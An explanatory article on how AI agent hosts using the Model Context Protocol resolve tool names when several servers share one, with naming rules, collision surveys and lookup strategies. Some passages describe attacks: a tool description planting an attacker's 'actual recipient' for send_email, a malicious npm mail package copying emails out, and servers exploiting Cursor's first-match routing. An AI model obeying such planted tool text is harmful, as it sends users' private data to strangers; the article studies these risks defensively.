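# How Language Agents Resolve Tool Names When Several Tools Share One

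## From a user's request to an executed tool call

A language agent is a program in which a language model can act as well as write. The model itself only produces text, so it can compose an email but cannot send one. The program around it therefore provides tools, which are operations that software can run for the model, such as sending an email or querying a database. When the model's output names a tool, the software runs it and returns the result to the model as text. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, describe the model as a controller that triggers the execution of tools by selecting them and emitting structured arguments for them.

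The tool's name links the model's choice to the action that runs. This works as long as each name belongs to one tool, but an agent may have tools from many publishers, and two publishers can easily pick the same name. The action that runs may then differ from the one the user wanted or the one the model chose.

### Tools, definitions and the Model Context Protocol

A model knows a tool only through its definition, which consists of a name, a description in ordinary prose and an input schema (a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts). A definition for an email tool might look like this:

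```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email to one recipient.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":      { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body":    { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The code that contacts a mail system is somewhere else, and the model never sees it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced, is a common standard for delivering such definitions to agents and carrying calls back. Without a shared standard, connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate adapters. Li and colleagues write that a shared standard reduces the work to roughly M + N, so ten applications and a hundred tools need about 110 pieces of work instead of 1,000. The protocol is now very widely used, and Model Context Protocol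 (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. However, Li and colleagues note that MCP standardises "interoperability rather than meaning", so two tools can both follow the protocol and share the name `send_email` but do quite different things.

MCP has three parts. The host is the application the user works in, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It gathers tool definitions, sends them to the model and carries out the calls the model returns. A server is a program that offers one or more tools and runs them, on the user's machine or the publisher's. A client is a small component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principles that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server should not be able to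 read all of it or see into other servers.

### Emailing the report to Dana

Suppose a user types "email the report to Dana". Dana's address and the text of the report are already in the conversation, and for the moment the host has a single mail server.

Before the user types anything, the host's client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. If there are several servers, the host does this for each one and merges the results. In the Model Context Protocol's published sample code, a short loop appends every server's tools to one list. The host can keep a copy of this list, and a server can notify the host when its tools change.

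The host then builds a request to the model. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025), this request contains the host's standing instructions, the tool list, and the context, which includes what the user has just asked. The tool list has no protected channel of its own. Anthropic's *Define tools* says that its interface builds a system prompt (the block of instructions that precedes the conversation) from the tool definitions and any instructions from the developer. OpenAI's interface also injects the definitions into the system message, and developers pay for them as input, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*. Text written by a tool's publisher therefore appears beside the host developer's instructions.

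The model replies with a structured block that contains a tool name and arguments, in this case `send_email` with Dana's address and the report. This block is a request, and no email is sent until the host acts on it.

The resolver is the part of the host that looks up the returned name. In OpenAI's sample code, it is a branch that runs one function for `get_weather` and another for `send_email`, and raises an error for any other name. In MCP's sample code, a function takes only the tool name and returns the connection to the server that offers that tool. The host may then ask the user to confirm before it runs the tool. Li and Gao describe this as the default in MCP hosts, which also have an "auto-run" mode that skips the confirmation.

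The client now sends the call to the server. Without the protocol metadata that accompanies every request, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "dana@example.com",
      "subject": "Report",
      "body": "Hi Dana, here is the report. ..."
    }
  }
}
```

The server runs its code and returns a result. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model either calls another tool or tells the user that the email has been sent.

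The call has a field for the tool's name but none for the server, so the server that receives it depends on which connection the host uses. The July 2026 version of MCP also copies the tool name into a header of each web request, so that gateways (programs that stand between hosts and servers) can route calls without reading the request body. Routing this way takes less computation, and it means that gateways may also choose a call's destination by the tool's name.

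### Three bindings, and how each can fail

A binding is a link between a name and the thing it stands for. The email to Dana depends on three bindings, and a different part of the system makes each one.

| Binding | What makes it | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent to name | The model | The conversation and the prose of every definition in the list |
| Name to registered tool | The resolver | The host's merged list and its lookup rule |
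| Registered tool to running code | The server | Whatever code the server's operator has installed |

Two tools can share a name once the host connects to a second server. In this example, server A is the company's own mail service, and server B comes from a newsletter business and sends messages through that business's systems. Both offer a tool called `send_email`. MCP permits this. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a name should be unique within one server, and a host that combines several servers should distinguish duplicates itself, for example by adding a prefix. Here, the host shows the model two names, `A.send_email` and `B.send_email`.

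Server A's description reads "Send an email to one recipient." Server B's publisher describes its tool as the best way to send reports. The user meant the company's mail, but the model returns `B.send_email`. The resolver correctly finds server B, which works as described, and the report passes through a newsletter company. The binding from intent to name has failed even though every piece of software worked as designed. Ordinary marketing copy could cause this without anyone intending harm.

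The binding from name to registered tool fails when the model chooses the right tool but the host calls a different one. In Li and Gao's example, the model selects `send_email` from server B, but the host runs server A's tool of the same name. They reproduced this in a real host, the code editor Cursor, by comparing OpenAI's logs of the model's replies with the calls Cursor then made. The model's output alone would not have revealed the error.

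The code that runs when an agent calls a registered tool can turn malicious, as happened with the email package `postmark-mcp`. Postmark, a company that sends email on behalf of other firms' software, warned its customers that an impostor had published the package on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript software. The impostor built up trust over fifteen versions, then released version 1.0.16, which sent a blind copy of users' emails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists 1.0.16 as the version where the package turned malicious. Koi, the security firm that detected the change, traced it to a single line added to code that the impostor had copied from Postmark's repository.

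With this package installed, the model could pick the right tool name and the host could find the right entry in its list, but the email would still go to a stranger as well as Dana. Before any model was involved, the people who installed the package had also mistakenly treated its name on npm as proof of who was behind it. The scale of the damage is uncertain. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, but it reached its estimate of roughly 300 affected organisations by guessing that a fifth of those downloads were in active use.

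The email can also go to the wrong address when all three bindings hold, because they determine which code runs but not what input it receives. Li and Gao gave an unrelated tool, one that adds two numbers, a description claiming that the "actual recipient" for `send_email` was an attacker's address. In most of the host and model combinations they tried in 2025, the model filled in that address and the host sent the message. The adding tool never ran, since its description only had to be in the list of tools for the attack to work.

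### Why this differs from names in a programming language

Programming languages have long had rules for duplicate names. Python uses the definition in the nearest enclosing scope, meaning the innermost region of the program around the name that defines it. If a function defines its own `send_email`, a call inside that function uses that definition, even if the same name is defined elsewhere in the program. If no scope defines the name, Python raises an error. Anyone who knows the rules in the Python documentation's *Execution model* can work out from the program's text which definition a name refers to.

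The rules let ordinary programs, like agents, change what a name refers to. In one of the documentation's examples, a function prints the variable `i`, the program changes `i` from 10 to 42 before it calls the function, and the function prints 42. Agents differ from conventional programs in how an intent is bound to a name. A person writing a conventional program decides which function to call, writes its name once and can test the result. In an agent, the model makes that decision afresh for each request by reading descriptions, and its choice can vary from one run to the next. For this reason, Li and Gao ran each experiment five times for every pairing of host and model. The descriptions come from several publishers, each of which may want the agent to call its own tool.

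The host can look up tools by a rule as strict as Python's. In the system that Li and colleagues built at Alibaba Cloud, each tool has an identifier that joins the service's name to the tool's, and the software records at setup which service to call for each identifier. MCP leaves such choices to the host. It has no equivalent of Python's nearest scope, because neither server A nor server B encloses the other.

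A duplicate name also does not itself trigger an error. Under the specification, a server replies "Unknown tool" when it receives a call to a tool it does not have. But if servers A and B both have a `send_email` tool and the host sends A a call intended for B, A runs its own `send_email`. Server A is unlikely to detect the mistake, because the conversation that would reveal it stays with the host.

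Software packaging had a version of this problem, called dependency confusion. Willison's *10th February 2021* (2021) recounts how the security researcher Alex Birsan found that he could often run his own code inside a company by uploading a public package with the same name as one of the company's private ones. With one setting, Python's installer searched both the public and private catalogues and took whichever package had the highest version number. An attacker therefore needed only a matching name and a higher number, as Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* also describes.

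That installer applied a fixed rule that a company could learn and work around, but there is no published rule for how a model chooses between two tool descriptions.

### What a wrong binding can cost

The mildest outcome is a failed task. If server B's tool requires a template number where server A's takes free text, server B will reject the call. Under MCP, the host should pass this rejection back to the model as feedback so that it can correct the arguments and try again. The model may well retry the same wrong tool, but the transcript will show that something went wrong.

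Sending data to the wrong party is more serious, because the task can appear to succeed. Dana gets the report, the tool returns a success message, and the operator of server B has a copy of a document that should have stayed inside the company. The wrong tool can also do something nobody asked for. If server B's `send_email` treats its input as a newsletter issue, the report goes to every subscriber and cannot be recalled.

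The specification's general safeguard is to let a person refuse a call before it runs, but a confirmation box that shows only `send_email` and Dana's address looks the same for server A and server B. The user may see even less after the call, since three of the four hosts that Li and Gao examined displayed only a short summary by default. The user would read that the email had gone out and have no reason to look further.

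## How tools are named, how often names repeat, and what prefixes fix

If every tool had a unique name, a user could tell server A's `send_email` from server B's in a confirmation box. MCP's naming rules don't ensure unique names, and publishers often choose the same obvious words. Server prefixes distinguish most tools, but prefixed names can still be identical, and the model still has to work out which tool the user wants.

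### MCP's rules for tool names

In the specification, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason. In the July 2026 version, every rule about tool names is a SHOULD, and so is the advice to hosts that combine several servers. A name should be unique within its server and have 1 to 128 characters, using only unaccented English letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Software should treat names as case-sensitive, so `getUser` and `getuser` are different names.

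Elsewhere on the same page, the Model Context Protocol sets stricter rules for header names than for tool names. A tool can ask for some of its arguments to go into headers of the web request, and each header name MUST be unique within that tool's schema. Hosts that reach servers over the web MUST leave out any tool that breaks this rule. The protocol doesn't require them to leave out a tool whose own name is a duplicate, contains spaces or runs to 300 characters.

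The official Python kit for building servers checks tool names, but it only logs warnings when a name breaks the rules, according to the documentation in Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*. One warning reads "Tool registration will proceed". A name that uses Cyrillic letters to look like another name would therefore still reach hosts.

These rules grew out of a proposal, SEP-986. Before it, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no standard format for names, and developers used different separators, capitalisation and character sets. The proposal was meant to make names predictable across hosts and to allow hierarchical names such as `user-profile/update`. The MCP project keeps the text as a historical record, and the rules have changed since.

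| | SEP-986 as accepted | November 2025 version | July 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 1–64 characters | 1–128 characters | 1–128 characters |
| Characters besides letters and digits | `_` `-` `.` `/` | `_` `-` `.` | `_` `-` `.` |
| Where a name should be unique | "Within their namespace" | Within a server | Within a server |
| Advice on combining servers | None | None | Tell duplicates apart, for example with a server prefix |

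SEP-986 did not define "namespace". By November 2025, Model Context Protocol had replaced the word with "server", which is clearer but does not specify what a host should do when two servers offer tools with the same name. The July 2026 version added advice on this, but the list of changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does not mention it, so a developer who updated a host from that list alone would have missed the advice.

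Under the new advice, hosts should not rely on a prefix made from a server's self-reported name to tell tools apart, because two servers can report the same name. The warning is timely because, under the July version, servers should also attach this name to every result, where a developer looking for a prefix will easily find it. A label that the host or the user assigns, such as the server's entry in the user's settings file, is safer.

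SEP-986 allowed dots and slashes for hierarchical tool names, but the publisher chooses the whole name, including any prefix. Server B can therefore name a tool `A.send_email`, and nothing in the name shows that it came from B. The proposal's security section reads, in part, "None," which is fair for a rule about length and characters.

Tool names must also follow the model provider's rules, which can be stricter than MCP's, or the provider will reject the request. Camp and Fenner, in *agent*, a change to the code editor Zed, quote the pattern that Anthropic's interface applied to tool names, which allowed up to 128 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. Because the pattern excludes dots, `admin.tools.list`, one of MCP's own examples of a valid name, would fail it. A host therefore has to rename some valid MCP tools before it can offer them to the model.

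### How often publishers choose the same name

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) found name collisions among 775 of the 12,643 tools on 1,470 MCP servers, or about 6%. The most common shared name was `search`, on 32 servers. `get_user` and `execute_query` were on 11 each, and `list_tables` was on 10. The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a registry with more than 7,000 entries, and picked popular ones by hand from Docker's MCP Hub. They launched each server to record its tools, and excluded servers that were empty, failed to launch or duplicated another's features.

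Because the servers were running, these are the names that a host would have received. The count is a poor guide to how often a user meets a collision, since nobody connects 1,470 servers at once. If someone picked ten of these servers at random, the chance that two or more offered `search` would be only about 2%, but a researcher might choose three search services for the same project, which would make a collision far more likely. The survey also left out the tools built into hosts, which can share a name with a server's tool.

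*Packaged, But Not Portable* (Sahu, 2026) gives a larger count, covering plugins for coding agents. A plugin is an installable bundle that can include MCP servers, commands, sub-agents (helper agents for particular jobs) and skills (named instruction files that the agent loads when a task matches them). Sahu searched GitHub for files that mark a plugin, then listed everything in each matching repository so that the collection would also include plugins with layouts the searches didn't cover. Sahu found 68,072 bundles in 30,655 public repositories.

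The skills in these bundles had 94,837 distinct names, and 28% of those names appeared in more than one plugin. Because the shared names are also the popular ones, 78% of individual skills shared a name with a skill in another plugin. Sahu also found that, of the 31,901 bundles that export a named capability of any kind, 81% shared at least one name with another bundle.

Some of this overlap comes from organisations that copy their own files. The most duplicated skill name appeared in 1,012 bundles, which belonged to only a handful of owners. When Sahu counted only collisions between different owners, the share of bundles with a collision fell from 81% to 74%, so most of the overlap is between separate publishers. The name shared by the most owners was `code-reviewer`, with 300, and `systematic-debugging` had 221.

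Sahu thinks authors mostly chose these names independently, because the contested ones describe common jobs. That is plausible for `code-reviewer`, but `systematic-debugging` is a less obvious choice, and some of its 221 owners may have copied a skill they liked. It matters little which of two identical copies runs until one owner edits theirs.

Sahu counts a plugin bundle, which exports about 13 named capabilities on average, if even one of those names appears anywhere else in the collection. The 81% figure is therefore not the chance that two installed plugins will clash, and it would tend to rise as people published more plugins, even if no user installed anything new. Sahu also took names from skills, sub-agents, commands and hooks (scripts that run at set moments), not from the tools inside each plugin's MCP servers. For these reasons, the gap between Microsoft's 6% and Sahu's 81% is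 not evidence that tool collisions have become more common.

Neither survey had data on which servers or plugins people install together, which host records would show best. Some indirect evidence suggests that people combine enough of them for names to matter. Sahu cites a widely used client that allows 128 tools per request, a limit that users can reach by enabling a handful of servers. Collisions have also broken Zed, where an earlier change (Fenner, *agent*) fixed an error that made requests fail whenever two servers used the same tool name.

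### Adding the source to the name

A qualified name includes the tool's source. Suppose a company's agent is connected to GitHub and to Jira, which tracks tasks, and both servers offer a tool called `create_issue`. The host can keep the two apart as follows:

1. It gives each server an identifier, here `github` and `jira`.
2. It joins each identifier to the tool's name, which produces `github_create_issue` and `jira_create_issue`.
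3. It records which server and which original name each qualified name stands for.
4. It shows the model only the qualified names.
5. When the model returns `jira_create_issue`, it looks up the record and sends a call for `create_issue` to the Jira server.

The server receives its own short name and needs no changes. Scandurra's *acp*, another change to Zed, includes a test of this last step in which the model calls `test_server_echo` and the server receives a call for `echo`. The scheme only works if the host looks up the call by its whole qualified name, and some hosts do not.

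Some hosts add a prefix to every server's tools, even when no names conflict. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts `mcp__`, the server's name and two more underscores before each tool name. A tool then keeps its name when the user installs something else. The names are longer, though, and the user may not see the prefix. Fenner's fix prefixed every server tool in Zed but kept the short name in the interface, so the name identified the server to the model but not to the user.

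Zed later switched to adding a prefix only when names conflict. This keeps most names short, but a name can start referring to a different tool in the middle of a conversation, as Scandurra's test happens to show. At first, only a server offers `echo`, so the model's call to `echo` goes to that server. The test then adds a built-in tool also called `echo`. Built-in tools keep their short names in Zed, so the server's tool becomes `test_server_echo` and the next call to `echo` runs the built-in one. Each call reaches the right tool for the tool list at that time. But the conversation now contains two calls to `echo` that ran different code, and a model that repeats the earlier call could run the wrong tool.

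A host that adds prefixes only on conflict also needs to check whether the prefixed name is taken. Suppose servers `mail` and `news` both offer `send_email`, and a third server offers `mail_send_email`. The host renames the tool from `mail` to `mail_send_email`, which matches the third server's tool. In Scandurra's code, whichever of the two the host processes later replaces the other.

A person can also make the choice. ToolHive, Stacklok's software for combining several servers into one, has a manual mode in which an administrator renames conflicting tools, for example calling GitHub's `gh_create_issue` and Jira's `jira_ticket`. The software refuses to start while any conflict remains. According to Stacklok's *Tool aggregation and conflict resolution*, administrators can instead rank the servers, so that the highest-ranked server keeps the name and ToolHive drops the other servers' tools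 with that name. Ranking is simple, but if only GitHub's `create_issue` remains, an agent may file a Jira task in GitHub. In GitLab's *Allow MCP tool prefixing*, users set a prefix in their connection settings, and GitLab's server adds it to its own tool names. The feature is for people whose hosts reject duplicate names or would make them write an alias for every tool.

Finally, a host can refuse to run with duplicates. TanStack, a set of libraries for web developers, raises an error when two tools have the same public name, and so does OpenAI's kit for building agents. TanStack's *DuplicateToolNameError* describes the common case, in which a developer adds a function called `web_search` alongside the model provider's own web search tool. Providers reject such a pair anyway, but TanStack raises the error before it sends the request. The user cannot have both tools until someone renames one,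 but a duplicate name never makes the agent silently call the wrong tool.

Each host picks its own format for qualified names, so one host may not recognise a name from another. easingthemes' *MCP Tool Naming*, a developer's guide, gives the example of a tool named `mcp__plugin_dx-aem_AEM__getNodeContent` in Claude Code and `AEM/getNodeContent` in GitHub's Copilot. An agent template that must work in both has to list both names. If it omits one host's name for the tool, that host ignores the other name without an error, and the agent lacks the tool.

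### When qualified names collide

Joining two names can produce the same result from different parts. With an underscore as the separator:

```
server a_b  +  tool c    =  a_b_c
server a    +  tool b_c  =  a_b_c
```

This can happen with ordinary names. A server called `mail` with a tool called `archive_search` and a server called `mail_archive` with a tool called `search` both produce the prefixed name `mail_archive_search`. The original tool names were different, so the prefix created the collision.

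The joined name is ambiguous because an underscore can belong to the server's name, the tool's name or the join. A separator that appears in neither name would solve this. The pattern that Camp and Fenner quote excludes slashes, which would otherwise be a natural choice because MCP no longer recommends them in tool names. Every character the pattern accepts can also appear in an ordinary tool name.

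The host assigns the server identifiers, so it can ban underscores in them instead. The first underscore in the joined name then always marks where the identifier ends, and two different pairs of identifier and tool name can never produce the same joined name. Stacklok says its prefixes guarantee unique names, and with its default underscore separator that holds as long as no server identifier contains an underscore. ToolHive also allows a prefix with no separator, as in `githubcreate_issue`, which makes accidental matches more likely.

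Separating the server and tool names with two underscores makes duplicate names less likely but still possible. For example, server `a_` with tool `b` and server `a` with tool `_b` both become `a___b`. To rule out duplicates, a host can build all the qualified names, compare them, and rename or reject any that match.

Hosts often have to reformat the identifiers too, which can make two of them identical. Camp and Fenner changed Zed because a user's server called "Azure DevOps" produced a tool name containing a space, which Anthropic's interface rejected. Zed now converts the identifier to lower-case words joined by underscores, so the tool becomes `azure_dev_ops_echo`. But this conversion turns both "My MCP Server" and "my-mcp-server" into `my_mcp_server`. If a user had both servers and each offered a tool with the same name, the two qualified names would be identical.

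Length limits cause a similar problem, because a host that shortens names may cut off the part that distinguished them. Zed allows 64 characters, half of what MCP now permits. Its published rule works like this:

1. Cut every tool name to 64 characters.
2. If two tools have the same name, work out how many characters are left for a prefix.
3. If at least two are left, cut the server's identifier to fit and join it to the tool's name with an underscore.
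4. If fewer than two are left, keep only the last tool with that name.

A tool name of L characters leaves room for the first 63 − L characters of the server's identifier. `send_email` has 10 characters, which leaves 53, so shortening will hardly ever matter. A 55-character name leaves only 8, so servers called `customer_support_eu` and `customer_support_us` would both be shortened to `customer`, and their tools would have the same name again.

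Scandurra's test uses a 62-character tool name, close to the limit, on servers `yyy` and `zzz`. The prefixes shrink to `y_` and `z_`, which are still different. If the servers had been named `github` and `gitlab`, both prefixes would have become `g_`, and one tool would have replaced the other. The test also includes a 63-character name on the same two servers, which leaves no room for a prefix, so only one of the two tools reaches the model.

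In a code comment, Zed's developers call this last case rare, and it probably is. But long names are common enough to have caused problems for other developers. Drupal, a system for building websites, limited its tool names to 64 characters so they would work with hosts. Its developers then found that Claude Code's prefix adds 10 to 19 characters or more, which pushed some names over the limit and caused errors. A server's publisher therefore can't be sure a name is short enough without knowing what the host will add.

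The maintainers of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools from Harvard, allowed for the prefix by having users call the server `tu` instead of `tooluniverse`, which cut Claude Code's prefix from 19 characters to 9 and left 55 for the tool's name. According to ToolUniverse's *MCP Tool Name Shortening*, the software then abbreviates long names word by word, so that "consultation" becomes "cons", and if two shortened names match, it adds a number to keep them distinct. If that number depends on the order in which the software reads the tools, the same name could refer to a different tool after an update. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, servers should list their tools in a consistent order, mainly to help with caching. That will probably make such changes less frequent, but it doesn't help when the publisher adds a new tool in the middle of the list.

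### Who should set the rule for plugins

On 24 July 2026, a working group published Agent Plugins 1.0.0, an open standard for packaging plugins so that one bundle can work in many hosts. It covers skills and MCP servers but has no rule for what happens when two plugins export the same name. The standard leaves how skills are presented to users and models up to each host.

Sahu argues that the standard describes each plugin on its own, although users run several together, and proposes four additions:

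- **A qualified identity.** Each capability would have a name of the form `plugin:capability`, with the short name as an alias for users.
- **A declared list of capabilities.** The plugin's manifest (the file that describes it) would state what the plugin exports, so that a host or registry could spot a conflict before installation. At present the host has to download the bundle and look through its folders. In 32% of bundles, authors already try to list skills or MCP servers in the manifest, even though the standard requires hosts to ignore those fields.
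- **A rule for conflicts.** The standard would define whether one capability wins, the user chooses or the host reports an error. Sahu thinks any of the three would be better than leaving it to each host.
- **Relations between plugins.** A plugin could state that it needs another plugin, cannot work alongside it, or requires a certain version.

The working group had already declined a proposal very similar to the first and third of these. According to Sahu, the group replied that it had deliberately left out rules for handling collisions because they would ask too much of host developers. Sahu objects that the group considered the burden on developers without any measurement of the burden on users, and offers the collision rate as that measurement. If each host decides for itself, the same two plugins can behave differently in different hosts, which is what the standard was supposed to prevent.

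The collision rate is only a partial answer to the group. It measures how often names overlap across a public collection, but the harm to users depends on which plugins they install together and what goes wrong when names collide. The group also has a practical point, because hosts work under different constraints. For instance, Anthropic's interface does not accept the colon in `plugin:capability` as part of a tool name.

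That is a reason to let hosts choose how a name looks, though, and a standard can allow this while still fixing which capability the name refers to. Open Plugin, a very similar specification, recommended `plugin:component` for skills and a longer form with underscores for MCP tools, and let hosts adapt the format. Hosts could ignore such a recommendation, so it would not give users the consistency Sahu wants, but it would impose little on hosts.

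Even qualified names could collide, because plugin names in the standard are short strings with no owner attached. Two publishers can both call their plugin `devtools` and both export `devtools:code-reviewer`. Preventing this requires someone to check who owns the name `devtools`. The working group has begun a draft of version 1.1.0, but Sahu reports that the namespacing under discussion there applies within a single plugin, whereas the collisions happen between plugins.

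### Which "search" the user wants

Suppose a host uses prefixes to give each tool a unique name, and offers the model `drive_search`, `mail_search` and `web_search`. A user types "search for the contract with Dana's company". The host will send the call to the server that matches whichever name the model returns. But the user has not said where the contract is, and the prefixes only show where each tool looks. The model has to guess from the conversation and the tool descriptions, or ask the user.

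Many tools do the same job under different names. The Microsoft researchers found `web_search`, `search_web`, `websearch`, `brave_web_search` and `tavily_web_search`, among others, all distinct without a prefix. They were also concerned about tools that look nothing alike. In their example, an agent can work with GitHub through a web browser, the command line or GitHub's MCP server. If it switches branches in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, so an agent that moves between the three can lose track of its work.

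A prefix helps more when the model can infer something about the tool from it. `jira_create_issue` is informative because Jira is a well-known product, whereas `server2_create_issue` only distinguishes the tool from others called `create_issue`. Stacklok describes a common arrangement in which a company runs several copies of the same server with different levels of access. Prefixes distinguish two copies of a `fetch` tool, but the model also has to know which copy to use for a confidential page. An administrator can put that information in the identifier or the description, and ToolHive lets administrators edit both.

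Users can also supply the missing information by naming a server in the request. Zed's *Model Context Protocol* documentation suggests this because it "can help the model pick tools from that server", but warns that reliability varies between models. For users who want to be sure the agent uses a particular server, Zed recommends a profile that turns off tools that might conflict with it, so they aren't offered to the model.

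## How agent software turns a returned name into a call

The resolver can send a call to the wrong server even when the model returns the right tool name. It looks up a name such as `A.send_email` in a list or table of the tools the host has loaded, and returns the connection the host should use. No model is involved in this step, so the same name and table should give the same connection every time. Mistakes are therefore easy to reproduce, but a better model won't fix them.

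If the host shows the model prefixed names, the resolver also has to translate them back into the short names that the servers expect. A careless translation discards the information about which server should receive the call.

### Four rules for looking up a name

Suppose the user's settings file lists server A, the company's mail service, above server B, the newsletter business. The host shows the model `A.send_email` and `B.send_email`. A simple resolver removes the prefix from whatever the model returns, then goes down the list until it finds a match:

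```python
def first_match(name):
    short = remove_prefix(name)        # "B.send_email" becomes "send_email"
    for tool in tools:                 # A's tools, then B's
        if tool.short_name == short:
            return tool.connection
```

Every email now goes through A, including any for which the model chose B. If the user moves B to the top of the settings file, every email goes through B.

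A resolver can instead build a table in advance, with one entry for each short name:

```python
table = {}
for tool in tools:
    table[tool.short_name] = tool.connection    # B's entry replaces A's
```

Here the last registration wins, and every email goes through B. A developer can end up with this rule by accident, because in most programming languages a second value stored under the same key silently replaces the first. This rule is riskier than first match for someone who adds servers over time, since a new server can take over a name that an older tool was using. First match protects the older tool if the host adds new servers at the end of the list, but then the new server's tool never runs.

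Two more lines inside the loop, before the assignment, turn the silent replacement into an error:

```python
    if tool.short_name in table:
        raise DuplicateName(tool.short_name)
```

Some agent software refuses to run when two tools share a name, which prevents calls to the wrong tool but also stops the agent from doing any work. *Resolving Tools Name Conflicts with Multiple MCP Node in AI Agent*, a thread on the forum of the automation software n8n, describes one such case. A user had connected two copies of a server for Grafana, which displays monitoring data, one for a development system and one for the live system. Their tools had the same names, so n8n refused to run the agent and told the user to rename the tools. The user had already given the two connections different names in n8n, but the check ignored those names, and nobody in the thread offered a solution.

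The fourth rule uses a stable identifier, which the host assigns when the user adds a server. It stays the same if the server changes its name or the user reorders the settings file. The table then has an entry for each pair of server and tool:

```python
table[(tool.server_id, tool.short_name)] = tool.connection
```

This table can hold both `send_email` tools. The host also records which pair each displayed name stands for, so `B.send_email` leads to B's identifier and B's tool. The host can instead look up the whole qualified name, with the same result, as long as each qualified name is unique.

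| Rule | Model returns `A.send_email` | Model returns `B.send_email` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First match on the short name | A runs | A runs |
| Last registration wins | B runs | B runs |
| Error on duplicates | Nothing runs | Nothing runs |
| Stable identifier | A runs | B runs |

Only a lookup by stable identifier finds the tool the model chose in both cases. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposal for infrastructure to connect agents across organisations, recommends storing the server and package version with every tool, so that software never treats two tools as one just because their names match.

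The same information is useful in records of past calls, because it shows which server handled each one. In *How response api dealing with two mcp with different server_label*, a developer posted the full record of a request to OpenAI's interface with two MCP servers that both offered `ask_question`. The `server_label` field beside the tool's name shows that the first server ran. The developer suspected that the second would never run. The posted call can't settle that, because both entries led to the same documentation service with the same description, so the second was no better a choice than the first.

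### Li and Gao's test of four hosts

A user can't usually tell which rule a host follows. Li and Gao found out by building their own servers and connecting them to Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in each host except Claude Desktop, which supported only the Claude model. They ran each of the ten pairings of host and model five times.

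For the experiment on identical names, Li and Gao gave Cursor two servers, `email-mcp-server` and `mcp-tools`, each with a `send_email` tool. Each tool returned a different success message to show which one had run. The user asked for an email saying "hola". In the OpenAI log they published, the model returned the full name of the `mcp-tools` version, but the success message came from `email-mcp-server`.

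When several tools shared a name, Cursor always ran the first one in its list, regardless of which one the model chose. It showed the model each tool's name with the server's name as a prefix, but ignored the prefix when it made the call. The list followed the order of the servers in the user's configuration file, so a server near the top received calls the model had addressed to servers further down.

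Li and Gao report this fault only in Cursor. The other three hosts used the same protocol, which suggests that the cause was a mistake in Cursor and not something MCP makes unavoidable. The result is also weak evidence of how often attackers could benefit. Li and Gao present their repeated runs as evidence that an attack is possible, not as an estimate of its success rate, and an attacker's server would have to be listed above its target in the configuration file. In the published log, the victim's server was listed first and received an email that the model had addressed to the experimental server. A user with two honest servers could also lose calls in this way by accident.

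Tool descriptions can also contain short names. On the registry mcp.so, Li and Gao found an email-reading tool whose description tells the model to use `mark_email_as_handled` afterwards. The publisher presumably meant the tool of that name on the same server. If another server offers a tool with the same name, the model has to choose between them, and a first-match host may run the wrong one even if the model chooses correctly. Across four registries, Li and Gao found five servers whose tool descriptions directly invoke other tools and whose publishers seemed unaware of this risk.

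### Calls to tools that have gone

Li and Gao also examined names whose tools had been removed. Suppose the user removes server A but continues the conversation. The host deletes A's tools from its list, but the conversation still contains an earlier call to `A.send_email`. When the user asks to send another email, the model finds no suitable tool in the list and returns the old name, copied from the conversation.

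None of the four hosts checked whether the returned name was still in the current list. They attempted the call, and when it failed, they passed the error to the model, which could then pick another tool that was wrong for the task. Windsurf handled these cases best and Cline worst, and results also varied between models.

A user can run into this problem without meaning to remove anything. When someone closes and reopens Cursor, it restarts its server connections and restores the old conversation, which may mention tools that a server no longer offers. All four hosts save conversations. The host's list can also be out of date. *Tools missing in client*, a help page by the automation company Zapier, explains that some hosts keep an old copy of the list until the user refreshes it, and that Claude Desktop may take a few hours to update unless the user restarts it.

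Calling a removed tool could be more dangerous when another tool shares its name. If server B is still connected and the host looks up short names, a call to the old `A.send_email` will match B's tool. Instead of failing, the call will send the company's report through the newsletter business. Li and Gao do not report testing this combination, but the outcome follows from the first-match rule.

The basic protection is to check the full name against the current table and refuse the call if the name isn't there. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes a system that does this. Each tool announces when it comes online, every part of the system updates its own table, and the system explicitly refuses calls to tools that have gone offline.

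The same system lets a new program take over a tool's name if its input schema matches the old program's. Anything that depended on the old program then uses the new one without a restart. This is convenient for repairs, but a matching name and schema don't show that the new program comes from the same publisher, so the operator has to control who can make the swap.

### Cursor's routing fault from 2025 to 2026

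Cursor users had been finding the same fault. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user of version 0.48.2 had connected GitHub and Obsidian, a note-taking program. Both offered `get_file_contents`, and requests for a note went to GitHub's tool, which failed because it required a repository owner. In *MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly*, GitHub and Linear, a task tracker, both offered `list_issues`, and calls meant for Linear went to GitHub. When the user reversed the order of the two servers, calls meant for GitHub went to Linear.

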